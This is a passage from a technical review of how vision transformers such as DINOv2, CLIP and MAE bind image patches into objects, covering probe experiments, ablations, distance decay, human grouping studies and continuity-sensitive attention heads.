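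Li, Salehi and colleagues then ran the full quadratic probe on seven encoders. Depth in the table runs from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. The share of errors removed is the probe's accuracy minus 72.6%, divided by 27.4%, which is the error rate of always giving the same answer.

| Encoder | Best accuracy | Gain in points | Errors removed | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 | 51% | 1.00 |
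| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 | 59% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 11.6 | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 10.3 | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 3.7 | 14% | 0.13 |

The supervised encoder learned from ImageNet photographs, each with one category label. It, CLIP and MAE are all vision transformers of the same size (Large), so the differences in their results support the claim that binding depends on training and does not follow automatically from the architecture.

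An appendix adds a stronger baseline, a rule that uses only the distance between the two patches, which scores 77.16%. MAE scores below that. CLIP's lead shrinks from 10.3 points to under 6, and DINOv2-Large's from 17.6 to 13. These smaller leads better indicate how much the embeddings add, although distance still affects the result in ways that Singal (2026) measured in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*.

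Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a probe makes. CLIP's probe is 82.9% accurate, so it is wrong on 17.1% of pairs. If all of those errors were same-object pairs marked as different, it would be missing 62% of the same-object pairs. If they were all different-object pairs marked as the same, it would be wrongly joining 24% of the different-object pairs. A model with the first problem would split single animals into pieces, while one with the second would merge separate animals.

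### CLIP and the encoder in LLaVA

CLIP's row matters most for vision-language models because LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder. However, Li, Salehi and colleagues describe their CLIP as the version for 224-pixel images, while the LLaVA models use the 336-pixel version, according to *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026). The two versions are closely related, so it would be surprising if only one of them bound patches, but nobody has published the same probe on LLaVA's own encoder.

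Part of CLIP's deficit may come from the size of its patches relative to the picture. In the first version of the paper, CLIP's best accuracy is 84.8% on a grid of only 16 by 16 patches. Li, Salehi and colleagues suggest there that a coarse grid may lower accuracy because one patch then mixes content from several objects.

In that run, CLIP's accuracy did not climb through the layers as DINOv2's did. Its best layer, at depth 0.65 (about layer 15 of 24), was therefore probably only slightly more accurate than the others, which does not establish that CLIP binds patches there. The fairly level accuracy also suggests that some information about which patches go together is available well before object names, which appear in the token maps only after about layer 11. In the early layers, though, the probe may be relying mostly on nearness and matching colour.

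Li, Salehi and colleagues think captions explain CLIP's result. A phrase such as "the red car" could act as a pointer to the car and pull all its patches together. But in a picture with two red cars, the same phrase would also pull the patches of both cars towards each other, so the explanation fits grouping by category better than grouping by individual object.

Explanations of this sort also call for caution because the paper has given plausible ones, based on the training objective, for two different orders of the scores. The first version, from October 2025, listed the lower three scores as 84.2% for CLIP, 82.9% for MAE and 76.3% for the supervised encoder. It argued that MAE binds because filling in a patch between two objects requires working out which one the patch belongs to, and that supervised training binds poorly because it rewards naming only the main object. The version in the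 conference proceedings has the order shown in the table and says that class labels "still provide" useful signals about object identity.

The corrected table therefore does not support the opening section's guess that predicting missing patches might teach binding better than captions do. Singal reused the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs and got the same order as the corrected table, with an AUC of 0.85 for CLIP and 0.54 for MAE. However, *Objects as Addresses* puts MAE among the strongest encoders when the comparison uses attention instead of embeddings.

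### Identical cars

Ordinary photographs rarely contain exact duplicates, so Li, Salehi and colleagues built a picture in which binding is hard. It has two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. They applied the trained probe at each layer of DINOv2-Large and coloured every patch by its score when paired with a chosen patch.

In the early layers, the high scores follow surface appearance, such as red bodywork or the boat's hull. In the middle layers, they concentrate on the object that contains the chosen patch, and individual objects are separated best. In deeper layers, the high scores spread to the whole category, such as all the red cars, and the separation between individuals fades.

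In a simpler picture, with two identical cars and a boat, pairs of patches from the same object start with scores around 0.5, meaning the probe's output is uncertain. Their scores move towards 1 with depth, though a few stay near 0 even in deep layers. Pairs with one patch on each car correctly score near 0 before layer 12. Their scores then drift upwards, and by the last layer many are at 1, as if the two cars were the same object.

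DINOv2-Large scores highest on ADE20K at layer 18, several layers after the cars' representations have started to merge. This is probably because exact or near duplicates make up only a small part of the ADE20K pairs. An encoder can get worse at telling one car from another while becoming more accurate on all the pairs that involve a car and a road. The layer with the best overall score therefore may not be the best for telling apart individual objects of the same kind, which matters for tasks such as counting zebras.

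Only position can distinguish the identical cars. Without position vectors, two patches with the same pixels would have equal embeddings at every layer. Li, Salehi and colleagues therefore propose that the network uses position to bind patches into objects, then discards it in later layers to make room for semantic information. They trained linear probes to recover each patch's row and column, and the probes' error rose markedly at layer 21.

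The timing fits only in part. The cars begin to merge around layer 12, so something other than the jump at layer 21 must start the process. The network may also still distinguish the cars even when the probe's scores merge them, since *Objects as Addresses* found that attention heads late in DINOv2 keep identical copies apart.

### A subspace for binding

Li, Salehi and colleagues assume that each embedding is a sum of two parts, $h=f+b$. The feature part $f$ covers colour, texture, shape and the like, and the binding part $b$ marks which other patches the patch belongs with. Identical objects offer a way to isolate $b$. They took four copies of the same red car, A to D, and aligned the patch grid so that patch $i$ of each car shows the same piece of bodywork. Subtracting then cancels the features, at least approximately:

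$$h(B_i)-h(A_i)\approx b(B_i)-b(A_i)$$

If every patch of car B carries the same tag, this difference should be about the same for all $i$. Li, Salehi and colleagues computed the differences of B, C and D from A and plotted them along the three directions in which they vary most. The differences formed three clusters, one for each car, that flat boundaries can separate. They conclude that the binding signal occupies a low-dimensional subspace, meaning a few directions among the thousand or so that an embedding has.

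The clusters are real, but a tag for each car is only one possible explanation. If car B stands ten columns to the right of car A, then each of B's patches is ten columns to the right of its counterpart. An embedding that recorded each patch's column would also produce a constant difference and a tight cluster, without any object tag. Li, Salehi and colleagues allow for this in a way, by assigning any difference due to position to the binding part, so "binding" in this experiment partly means location.

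The low dimension is also less informative than it looks, because the centres of three clusters lie in a single plane however many dimensions the space has. If the clusters are tight, two or three directions will always separate them. A picture with twenty identical cars would be a better test of how many directions the encoder needs.

For natural photographs, where duplicates are rare, Li, Salehi and colleagues use the probe itself to extract the binding part of each embedding. They multiply the embedding by the probe's matrix and call the result its binding vector. They assume this vector contains no feature information, a simplification they list among the paper's limitations.

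They also tested whether the signal has the same form at different depths. A probe that compares one patch's embedding at layer 15 with the other's at layer 18 reached 83.3% accuracy, against 89.0% and 90.1% for probes within each layer. Much of the relation can therefore still be detected across layers, but a good part of the accuracy depends on taking both embeddings from the same layer.

The proceedings version includes one picture of several overlapping deer, with the probe's scores from layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. The scores separate the deer from one another, and for one deer they pick out regions that do not touch. A model needs to do this to join the head and rump of a zebra behind a tree trunk. But this is a single illustration, with no count of how often the probe succeeds on such cases, and the separate pieces of the deer are close together and look alike. A quantitative test would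 compare pairs of pieces from one deer with equally distant pairs from two different deer.

### Does the network use the signal?

Li, Salehi and colleagues also looked for signs that the encoder itself uses the binding information a probe can read, starting with attention. If this information at one layer directs attention at the next, each patch should attend more to patches with which it has a high IsSameObject score. Using the picture of two cars and a boat, they correlated the scores at a layer with the attention weights one layer later. Two plots for middle layers show correlations of 0.163 and 0.201. The association was weaker in early layers, and in deep layers some background patches received a lot of attention despite low scores.

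Li, Salehi and colleagues take the middle-layer result to mean that the model uses the binding signal. The correlations are statistically significant, but they account for only about 3% and 4% of the variation in attention. The researchers expected a modest figure because attention serves many purposes. The larger problem is that nearness and similar colour could raise both the probe's score and the attention weight, so the two would correlate even if no attention head used the binding signal.

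Their ablations come closer to a test of use. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they shuffled the binding vectors among the patches of a picture and left the rest of each embedding alone. In a second experiment they used the true outlines of the objects to move each patch's binding vector towards the average for its object:

$$\tilde b_i=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j\in I}b_j+\alpha\,b_i$$

Here $I$ is the set of patches on the object. Setting $\alpha=1$ changes nothing, and setting $\alpha=0$ gives all of the object's patches the same binding vector.

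They then retrained linear classifiers on the encoder's output to do semantic and instance segmentation on part of ADE20K, and scored them by the mean overlap between predicted and true regions. They also computed the DINO loss, which measures how much the encoder's outputs differ between views of the same image.

| Binding vectors at layer 18 | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO loss |
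|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |
| Halfway to the object's average | 44.91% | 36.37% | not computed |
| Equal to the object's average | 43.59% | 37.02% | not computed |

Full shuffling lowers the instance segmentation score by a fifth and the semantic segmentation score by about a ninth. A larger drop in instance segmentation is what one would expect if the vectors mark individual objects. The rise in the DINO loss is perhaps the strongest evidence in the table, because it comes from the encoder's own later layers, without retraining. Those layers evidently depend on something in the vectors that shuffling disrupts.

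It is less clear what they depend on, because semantic segmentation drops by almost five points even though it needs only the category of each patch. The later layers may use the grouping to determine categories, or the binding vectors may contain category information that the shuffle destroys. The last row of the table slightly favours the second explanation, since giving every patch of an object the same vector improves instance segmentation but slightly worsens semantic segmentation. Shuffling any set of directions would also produce embeddings unlike those from training, which could lower performance on its own. A useful control would be to shuffle an equally large set of random directions, which the ablation table does not include.

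The gains from the true outlines also deserve less weight, because the experimenters put the correct grouping into the embeddings and then trained a classifier to find it. If anything, the improvement in instance segmentation, less than two points, is surprisingly small for perfect grouping information.

Li, Salehi and colleagues state in the proceedings version that they have not established a causal relationship between binding and performance on downstream tasks. They tested only segmentation, so they do not know whether the signal helps with reasoning about a picture. They also ran the ablations only on DINOv2. For CLIP, and therefore for models like LLaVA that use it as their image encoder, the paper provides evidence that the signal can be decoded but no evidence that the model uses it.

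### Readable information and used information

Any probe shows only that some function of the embeddings predicts a label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that the function may depend on a correlate of the label, and that later layers may never use the property. For the IsSameObject probe, the obvious correlate is how close together the two patches are.

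One remedy is to remove the information and see what the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues (2021) with using this method, which they called amnesic probing, to make the distinction between decodability and causality explicit. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not correlate with the property's importance to the task. The shuffling experiment on DINOv2 is the same kind of test.

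A small counting experiment shows how much the information that can be decoded from a patch can differ from the information the network uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on an empty grid, which it did perfectly. They then ran it on two pictures, one with objects A and B and one with A alone, and copied one patch's embedding from one run into the other. If the answer changed, the network was using something in that patch.

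In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying the patch did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe read the count poorly, yet copying A's patch from the two-object run into the one-object run switched the answer from 1 to 2. Object A is the same in both pictures, so its patch must have held some information about the number of other objects, in a form that the probe mostly missed. The network uses the class token for its final answer. The count was readable in that token from the middle layers on, but copying the token affected the answer only in the last layers.

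This was a toy task, and with more objects the copied patches moved the answer toward the correct count but didn't always fully restore it. Still, the result affects how to interpret the layer-by-layer accuracies on ADE20K. A probe could read binding best at a layer where the network no longer uses it, and could score lower at the layers that do the binding.

The same gap between what a model encodes and what it answers appears in complete vision-language models. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on simple diagrams of five shapes joined by arrows. The model correctly answered which way an arrow pointed 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Yet linear probes could read the direction from its hidden states at better than chance.

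Their pilot runs also show that a probe can easily mislead. Some probes seemed nearly perfect at identifying the colour of a particular shape, but they were detecting whatever colour was in the patch, whether or not it belonged to that shape. Yoshida and colleagues fixed this by adding diagrams without the shape, so that the probe had to learn when to give no answer. They then corrupted the hidden states that the probes could read best. For some properties, the model's answers depended on those states. The model therefore uses some of the signals that probes can read, but the probes alone could not show which ones.

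## How binding weakens with distance

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can reach high accuracy by joining nearby patches, even if it fails on distant ones. Singal used the IsSameObject probe of Li, Salehi and colleagues and plotted its output for same-object pairs against the distance between the two patches. The output falls steadily with distance, then levels off above zero. Singal calls the distance over which it falls the spatial horizon of binding. In Singal's reading, the encoders represent local coherence and, more weakly, category, but not whole objects.

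The fall in the probe's same-object scores with distance looks reliable, but it may not show that binding weakens. Distant patches usually belong to different objects, so a good probe would score them lower even if binding stayed equally strong.

### Separating distance from object size

Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs from each picture, so always answering "different" would score only 50%.

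Distance is also correlated with object size, because only a large object can contain patches that are far apart. Singal therefore sorted the objects into size bands and compared pairs at different distances within each band. The table shows the average probability the probe gave that two patches belonged to the same object, for pairs that did, at layer 6 of 24 in DINOv3-Large. Sizes and distances are in patches.

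| Distance | Objects of size 8–16 | Size 16–32 | Size 32–64 | Size 64+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The columns are nearly the same up to ten patches, so distance matters much more than size. The bottom rows are less reliable. Singal attributes the rise to 0.62 to the small number of pairs in that cell. Also, if size means the number of patches an object covers, a compact object of 16 patches is only about four patches across. In the column for the smallest objects, pairs more than 15 patches apart could then come only from very thin objects or objects in separate pieces, so the bottom cells of different columns may cover different kinds of object.

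For other comparisons, Singal used matching. To remove the influence of object size, for example, you sort the pairs into bins by size, measure the effect of interest in each bin and take a weighted average of the results.

### The decay formula

Singal fitted the falling curve with an exponential term and a constant:

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

$d$ is the straight-line distance between two patches of one object, $a$ is the starting size of the part that depends on distance, $\lambda$ is the length scale over which that part shrinks, and $c$ is the value approached at large distances. On COCO photographs, the fit for DINOv3 gave $\lambda\approx5.5$ patches and $c\approx0.43$, with an $R^2$ of 0.97.

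At a distance of 5.5 patches, the distance term has dropped to $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its starting size. At 15 patches it is down to $e^{-15/5.5}$, or about 7%. The measured probability was 0.69 in the nearest bin. If that bin centres on about two patches, $a$ is roughly 0.37, and the formula gives 0.57 at 5.5 patches and 0.45 at 15. The measured value beyond 15 patches was 0.44. The nose and tail of the side-on zebra in the opening section are 18 columns apart, so the same fit would leave 4% of the distance term and put the probe's score for the pair almost at the floor.

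Singal found the decay with all three kinds of probe tried, but its size varied widely. On ADE20K, the drop from pairs under 4 patches apart to pairs over 15 apart was 0.19 for DINOv3 with the quadratic probe, 0.33 with a probe that multiplies only within single dimensions, and 0.44 with a small neural network. For DINOv2, the drops were 0.44, 0.32 and 0.36, in the same order. Singal therefore treats $\lambda$ as a range and claims only that a decay exists.

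CLIP has a similar curve on COCO, with $\lambda\approx7.6$ and $c\approx0.42$, so about 14% of the distance term remains at 15 patches. CLIP may not bind over a longer range than DINOv3, however, because a patch covers more of the picture when the grid is coarser. MAE's probe performed close to chance and showed no decay. Singal used only one layer and one probe per model in this comparison.

The formula's floor, $c$, is harder to estimate when $\lambda$ is long. At the last layer of DINOv2, Singal's fit gave $\lambda=15.7$ and a floor near zero. Pairs become scarce beyond about 17 patches, where the distance term is still about a third of its starting size, so that floor is an extrapolation past the data. A longer fitted $\lambda$ also tends to come with a lower fitted $c$. Both problems weaken Singal's tentative suggestion that DINOv2 moves from grouping by category to grouping by location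 in deeper layers.

That suggestion is based on only four layers per model, and the exponential fits poorly at the intermediate layers. The clearest contrast is that DINOv3 has a clean decay within the first quarter of its layers, while DINOv2 has one only in the last third. The two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause from this comparison.

### Large objects, parts and neighbours of the same kind

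The probe's accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. Singal attributes the drop to the horizon, since large objects contain many distant pairs, and the size bands support this. But the 97.5% is weak evidence of binding on its own. Any two patches of a tiny object are neighbours, so a rule that joined all neighbours would score 100% on these pairs, even though it would also merge every pair of objects that touch.

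ADE20K also marks the parts of some objects. Singal paired a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, with a patch on the whole mug. The probe joined these pairs as often as it joined two patches within the whole, and far more often than it joined patches of unrelated objects. This is reassuring but not surprising, since the mug's outline presumably includes its handle, and the training data would then already have labelled such pairs as the same object.

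The probe was less accurate on pairs from two different objects when both objects belonged to the same category. The gap was 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, each at the layer where it was largest. It was 12.6 points after matching on distance and 13.1 after matching on size, so neither distance nor size explains it. A simpler classifier, which thresholded the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, had gaps of only 4.8 and 6.0 points.

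Singal takes the difference between the probe and plain similarity as evidence that the probe detects a binding relation beyond shared features. A simpler explanation is that the probe relies on category, which training rewards because two patches of different categories never belong to one object. Such a probe will separate a zebra from a rock better than plain similarity does, but will do less well on two zebras. A larger difference then indicates category information and, if anything, weak information about individuals.

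On COCO, the size-matched gap was 10.5 points overall, but 27.8 points among objects under 24 patches. The larger gap is a concern for tasks such as counting zebras in a distant herd. Small neighbours are close together and alike, so neither distance nor category can separate them.

The gap does not grow steadily with depth. In DINOv2 it fell from 13.5 points halfway through the network to 4.0 at the last layer, even though the identical cars in the previous section merged more and more towards the end. Both results can hold because the gap compares pairs of objects from the same category with pairs from different categories, so it also shrinks if the probe gets worse at separating objects of different categories.

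### Why the occlusion result leaves fragments open

Singal concludes that occlusion does not affect binding. Objects that ADE20K flags as partly hidden at first seemed to bind about 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones. After Singal matched the objects on size, the difference was 0.3 ± 0.7 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 ± 0.5 in DINOv2.

Singal explains the original advantage by saying that occluded objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and more central. But according to the size result, larger objects should bind worse, and Singal does not reconcile the two. Matching removes the advantage, but it is unclear why the advantage existed.

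The bigger limitation is that the test compares occluded objects with unoccluded ones. Many occluded objects remain in one visible piece, like a person whose legs are behind a table, so most same-object pairs lie within that piece. Even when an object is cut into fragments, many pairs lie within one fragment. The average might therefore barely change even if the probe failed on every pair that spans a gap.

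In the earlier zebra example, the tree trunk covers columns 10 to 12. Patches in columns 9 and 13 are four columns apart on opposite sides of the trunk, and patches in columns 5 and 9 are four columns apart on the same side. The test for fragments is whether the first pair scores as high as the second, and higher than a pair from two different zebras on either side of the trunk. Singal did not make that comparison. The formula does not help either, because straight-line distance ignores whether the patches in between belong to the object.

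### Weaker binding or a sensible guess?

Suppose that 80% of training pairs two patches apart come from one object, but only 20% of those 15 patches apart do. Suppose also that two patches look alike to a degree that is twice as common within an object as between objects. This similarity doubles the odds that they belong to the same object. For patches two apart, the odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. For patches 15 apart, they rise from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%. The correct probability is therefore 56 points lower for the far pair, even though the two pairs are equally similar in appearance.

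A well-trained probe would show this drop even if the encoder bound distant patches as firmly as near ones, because near pairs are more likely than far pairs to come from the same object. Balancing the training set so that half of all pairs come from the same object does not remove this difference.

Measurements of photographs support the assumption about distance. In *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images* (2001), Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues asked people to divide photographs into meaningful pieces, then sampled pairs of points. The probability that both points lay in the same piece started at one and fell steadily with distance. In *Surface segmentation based on the luminance and color statistics of natural scenes* (2003), Fine, MacLeod and Boynton modelled the probability that two pixels share a surface as $e^{-r/r_0}$, where $r$ is their separation and $r_0$ is a constant, and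 used it as the prior in a Bayesian model of segmentation. Singal's distance term has the same form, so its exponential shape is no reason to prefer weakening binding over a learned prior, and Singal does not claim that it is.

The probe receives no coordinates, so it could use such a prior only if the embeddings reveal how far apart two patches are, which they do at least in part. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify which of 196 positions a patch occupied. In a supervised transformer with learned position embeddings, they were right 99.7% of the time. In four models with rotary embeddings, including a DINOv3 model, probes for row and column were 95–100% accurate at the edge of the image and 14–56% accurate inside it, compared with 7% for guessing.

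A same-object probe does not need exact positions. Mannes and colleagues shuffled the patch contents but kept the position signal, and found that nearby positions still had more similar embeddings than distant ones. In the rotary models, most of this structure was present a third of the way through the network. The clean decay with distance that Singal found in DINOv3 comes from a similarly early layer.

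Singal trained all three kinds of probe on pairs in which distance predicts the answer, so all three could have learned the same prior. Their agreement therefore does not resolve the objection.

The curve's floor is also hard to interpret because the curve contains only same-object pairs, and Singal does not report the average score for distant pairs from different objects. Singal gives the floor a lot of weight, arguing that proximity cannot explain how often distant patches of one object stay bound. If pairs from different objects more than 15 patches apart average 0.10, a same-object score of 0.44 is good evidence that the encoder connects distant parts. If they also average 0.44, the probe cannot distinguish same-object pairs from different-object pairs at that distance.

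The same-category gap partly addresses this problem. It remains when pairs are matched on distance, so the probe must use something besides distance, though that may be only category. A better test would compare same-object and different-object pairs at equal distances. *Objects as Addresses* reports that nearness alone scores at chance when pairs are matched on distance and direction.

### People judging near and far pairs

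Psychologists had already asked people the same question, with better control of distance. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023), Adeli, Ahn and colleagues showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether both dots were on the same object. One dot was at the centre and the other was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away. They used the same distances for same-object and different-object trials, so the students could not infer the answer from distance.

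The students were right about 90% of the time. When both dots were on the same object, they answered faster if the dots were close together, but distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects. Adeli and colleagues tried to reproduce this by growing a region outward from the central dot, adding neighboring patches whose embeddings were similar to those already in the region. They used the number of steps needed to reach the second dot as the predicted reaction time. Like the students, the simulation took longer when dots on the same object were farther apart, but unlike them, it also showed a distance effect for dots on different objects.

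*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* by Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), a follow-up using the same data, gives the accuracy for each condition. People correctly answered "same" for 92% of the close same-object pairs and 90% of the far ones (the hit rates). They wrongly answered "same" for 11% of the close different-object pairs and 9% of the far ones (the false-alarm rates). They were therefore slightly less willing to say "same" for far pairs, but no worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The standard measure of this ability, d-prime, subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate after converting both to a normal scale. It was 2.79 for close pairs and 2.84 for far ones. Plotting only the hit rates, as Singal does for the probe, would make human binding appear to weaken slightly with distance.

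The bias was far stronger in an experiment reported in *Natural scene segmentation dynamics reveal iterative Bayesian inference* (Biswas, Vacher and colleagues, 2026). People saw photographs for 150 milliseconds and judged whether two marked places belonged to the same segment. The researchers also used each person's answers to map the segments that person saw. People answered "same" less often as the distance between the places grew, and the curve was nearly identical whether the person's own map put the places in one segment or two. In many cases a decaying exponential fitted both curves well. Someone who saw only the same-segment curve could easily have mistaken this bias for a limit on grouping.

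Adeli and colleagues also ran the two-dot task on encoders in their 2026 paper, and the results limit the objection to Singal. They trained a small network on the final-layer embeddings at the two dots, using about 30,000 examples with the same control of distance. With DINOv3, the network was right on 91.9% of the trials that people had seen, slightly above the human average, so the embeddings contain much more than information about nearness. However, category may account for a good part of the score, and the paper does not report the encoder's accuracy separately for each distance, so binding may still be weaker for far pairs than for near ones.

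MAE scored 80.7% on this task, well above the 70.6% and 72.2% of two supervised transformers. This is hard to reconcile with Singal's near-chance result for MAE. The models differed in size and the readouts in form, but the most likely reason for the conflict is that testing one layer with one probe was not enough to judge MAE.

### Possible causes

Singal lists four possible causes of the decay: the layout of the regions that influence each patch, a tendency of attention to stay local, position encoding, and the typical shapes of objects in the training data. Singal does not claim to know the actual cause. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) also hypothesizes that position embeddings determine how fast attention weakens with distance.

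Singal suggests disturbing the position signal next, which is fairly easy in the rotary models. Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations for rows, columns or both in trained models, and could then no longer read the corresponding coordinates from the embeddings. Repeating the distance measurement on such a model, with different-object pairs included, would show how much of the decay depends on position. The result would need careful interpretation, because disabling important rotations also lowers the model's image classification accuracy.

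## Attention heads that follow a continuous outline

Nearness and shared category can both make a probe look better at binding than it is. People also group by continuity, the Gestalt principle that pieces that form a smooth curve probably belong to the same object. Continuity could help an encoder tell apart two touching zebras, because each has its own outline even if their coats match. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) tested whether vision transformers use continuity and looked for the attention heads responsible.

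### Two identical blobs

Tartaglini and Lepori trained the quadratic probe of Li, Salehi and colleagues to judge whether two patches show the same blob, with a separate probe for each layer of seven encoders. Each test image contains two copies of one random, solid-coloured blob on a plain background. The copies have the same shape, size and colour, so a probe cannot separate them by appearance. They are only 5 to 12 pixels apart, less than the width of a patch, so a probe cannot fully separate them by nearness alone either.

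They then ran the probes on two scrambled versions of the images. In one version, they turned every patch containing part of a blob by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Each patch stayed in place, but the outline broke where it crossed from one patch to the next. In the other, they shuffled a blob's patches among the positions it occupied, without turning them. They also repeated the whole test with thin open curves instead of blobs.

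The table shows each encoder's best accuracy on whole shapes and on scrambled ones. For scrambled shapes, it uses whichever scrambled version scored higher. B/14, B/16 and B/32 are Base-size transformers with patches 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide, respectively.

| Encoder | Whole blobs | Scrambled blobs | Whole curves | Scrambled curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO B/16 | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
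| DINOv2 B/14 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE B/16 | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Supervised B/16 | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| Supervised B/32 | 95.5% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| CLIP B/16 | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| CLIP B/32 | 90.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

Scrambling lowered accuracy in every encoder, by 6.1 to 11.9 points for blobs and 9.4 to 16.6 points for curves. The drop is probably larger for curves because every patch of a thin curve contains a piece of the line. A patch from the middle of a blob is all one colour, so it looks the same whichever way it is turned.

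The probes still did far better than guessing on scrambled shapes. Always giving the more common answer would be right 50.1% of the time. DINOv2's probe beats that baseline by 48.6 points on whole blobs and 37.1 points on scrambled ones, so it keeps about three quarters of its advantage. Continuity therefore helps but isn't the only cue, since accuracy on scrambled blobs would otherwise have fallen to about 50%. Nearness probably explains much of the remaining advantage, because scrambling keeps each blob's patches within the same area.

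The outline's exact contribution is hard to measure this way because the probes were trained only on whole shapes. Part of the drop could come from the scrambled images looking unfamiliar. Training a second set of probes on scrambled shapes would show how much binding information the encoders still have without an outline.

MAE scores highest on whole blobs, although it came last on ADE20K and scored near chance in Singal's tests. To fill in a masked patch, a model has to continue any edge that enters the patch, so MAE may represent outlines well even if a probe can decode little else about objects from its embeddings.

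### The search for continuity heads

Each of these encoders has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. To find the heads that respond to continuity, Tartaglini and Lepori used images with one blob and slid one edge patch past its proper position. At $t=0$ the patch is aligned, so its piece of outline meets the pieces on either side. At other values of $t$ it is $|t|$ pixels out of place. For each head, they measured the attention from the neighbouring edge patches to the moved patch and took the highest value. They repeated this for every edge patch of the blob and averaged the results.

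A head could attend to the moved patch just because it is close by or contains an edge. They therefore took the same measurement with the patch turned by 90 or 270 degrees, which keeps its pixels but breaks the curve. (A half turn would often leave a straight piece of outline running in the same direction.) The continuity sensitivity index is the ratio of the two measurements, with a floor of 1:

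$$S(t)=\max\left(1,\ \frac{A(t)}{A_{\text{turned}}(t)}\right)$$

If the neighbours gave 8% of their attention to the aligned patch and 1% to the turned one, the index would be 8. It would also be 8 if those shares were 0.8% and 0.1%, although a head with such small weights would move little information between the patches. The index therefore measures how selective a head is, but not how much it contributes.

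In the highest-scoring heads, such as head 10 in layer 1 of CLIP B/16, the index peaks at $t=0$ and falls as the patch moves out of line in either direction. Most of these heads are in the first four layers. In DINOv2 and MAE, they also appear in layers 4 and 5, counting from zero. Two untrained transformers of the same design had an index of 1 everywhere except in the first layer, so training must produce the pattern in later layers.

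The same heads tend to respond to different kinds of image. Tartaglini and Lepori also computed the index on curves and on photographs of objects from ImageNet, then correlated the 144 heads' scores between each pair of image sets. The average correlation was 0.664, but the weakest was only about 0.29, judging from the largest p-value of 0.0005.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which did not begin as a study of binding, also found curve detectors in circuits from DINOv2 and CLIP. These detectors combine features for lines at different angles.

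### Removing five heads

To test whether continuity heads contribute to binding, Tartaglini and Lepori used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average output and so removes what is specific to the image. For each layer's probe, they ablated the five heads with the highest index in the layers leading up to it. They then compared the loss of accuracy on whole and scrambled shapes:

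$$\text{selectivity}=\Delta_{\text{whole}}-\Delta_{\text{scrambled}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the drop in accuracy in percentage points. Heads that help by following outlines should matter more when there is an outline, so their selectivity should be positive.

The effect was positive for blobs in at least one layer of every encoder. As a control, Tartaglini and Lepori ablated 20 random sets of heads for each probed layer, matching the continuity set's number of heads in each earlier layer. The continuity heads were typically more selective than the random ones in at least one layer per model, but not throughout the network. Because the effect is weak in some encoders, they claim a role for the heads only in "many of the models" and call the results positive but somewhat preliminary. They also note that many encoders have more than five plausible continuity heads, so some random sets probably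 included a few, which would make the continuity heads look less distinctive than they are.

Other features of the analysis make the evidence look stronger than it is. The main results show the most selective layer for each encoder, chosen after the results were known. The plots of the controls show the middle half of the random results. A set of heads with no special role would land above that band in about a quarter of layers, or three out of twelve, so beating the controls in one layer is weak evidence that the heads have a special role.

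Selectivity can also be positive without any link to outlines, because the probe is more accurate on whole shapes to begin with, so the same proportional loss produces a larger drop. If an ablation removed a fifth of the DINOv2 probe's advantage over guessing on each kind of blob, accuracy would drop by 9.7 points on whole blobs and 7.4 on scrambled ones, giving a selectivity of 2.3. The random sets only partly control for this, since the continuity heads might be more important to the encoder in general.

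### From neighbouring patches to distant ones

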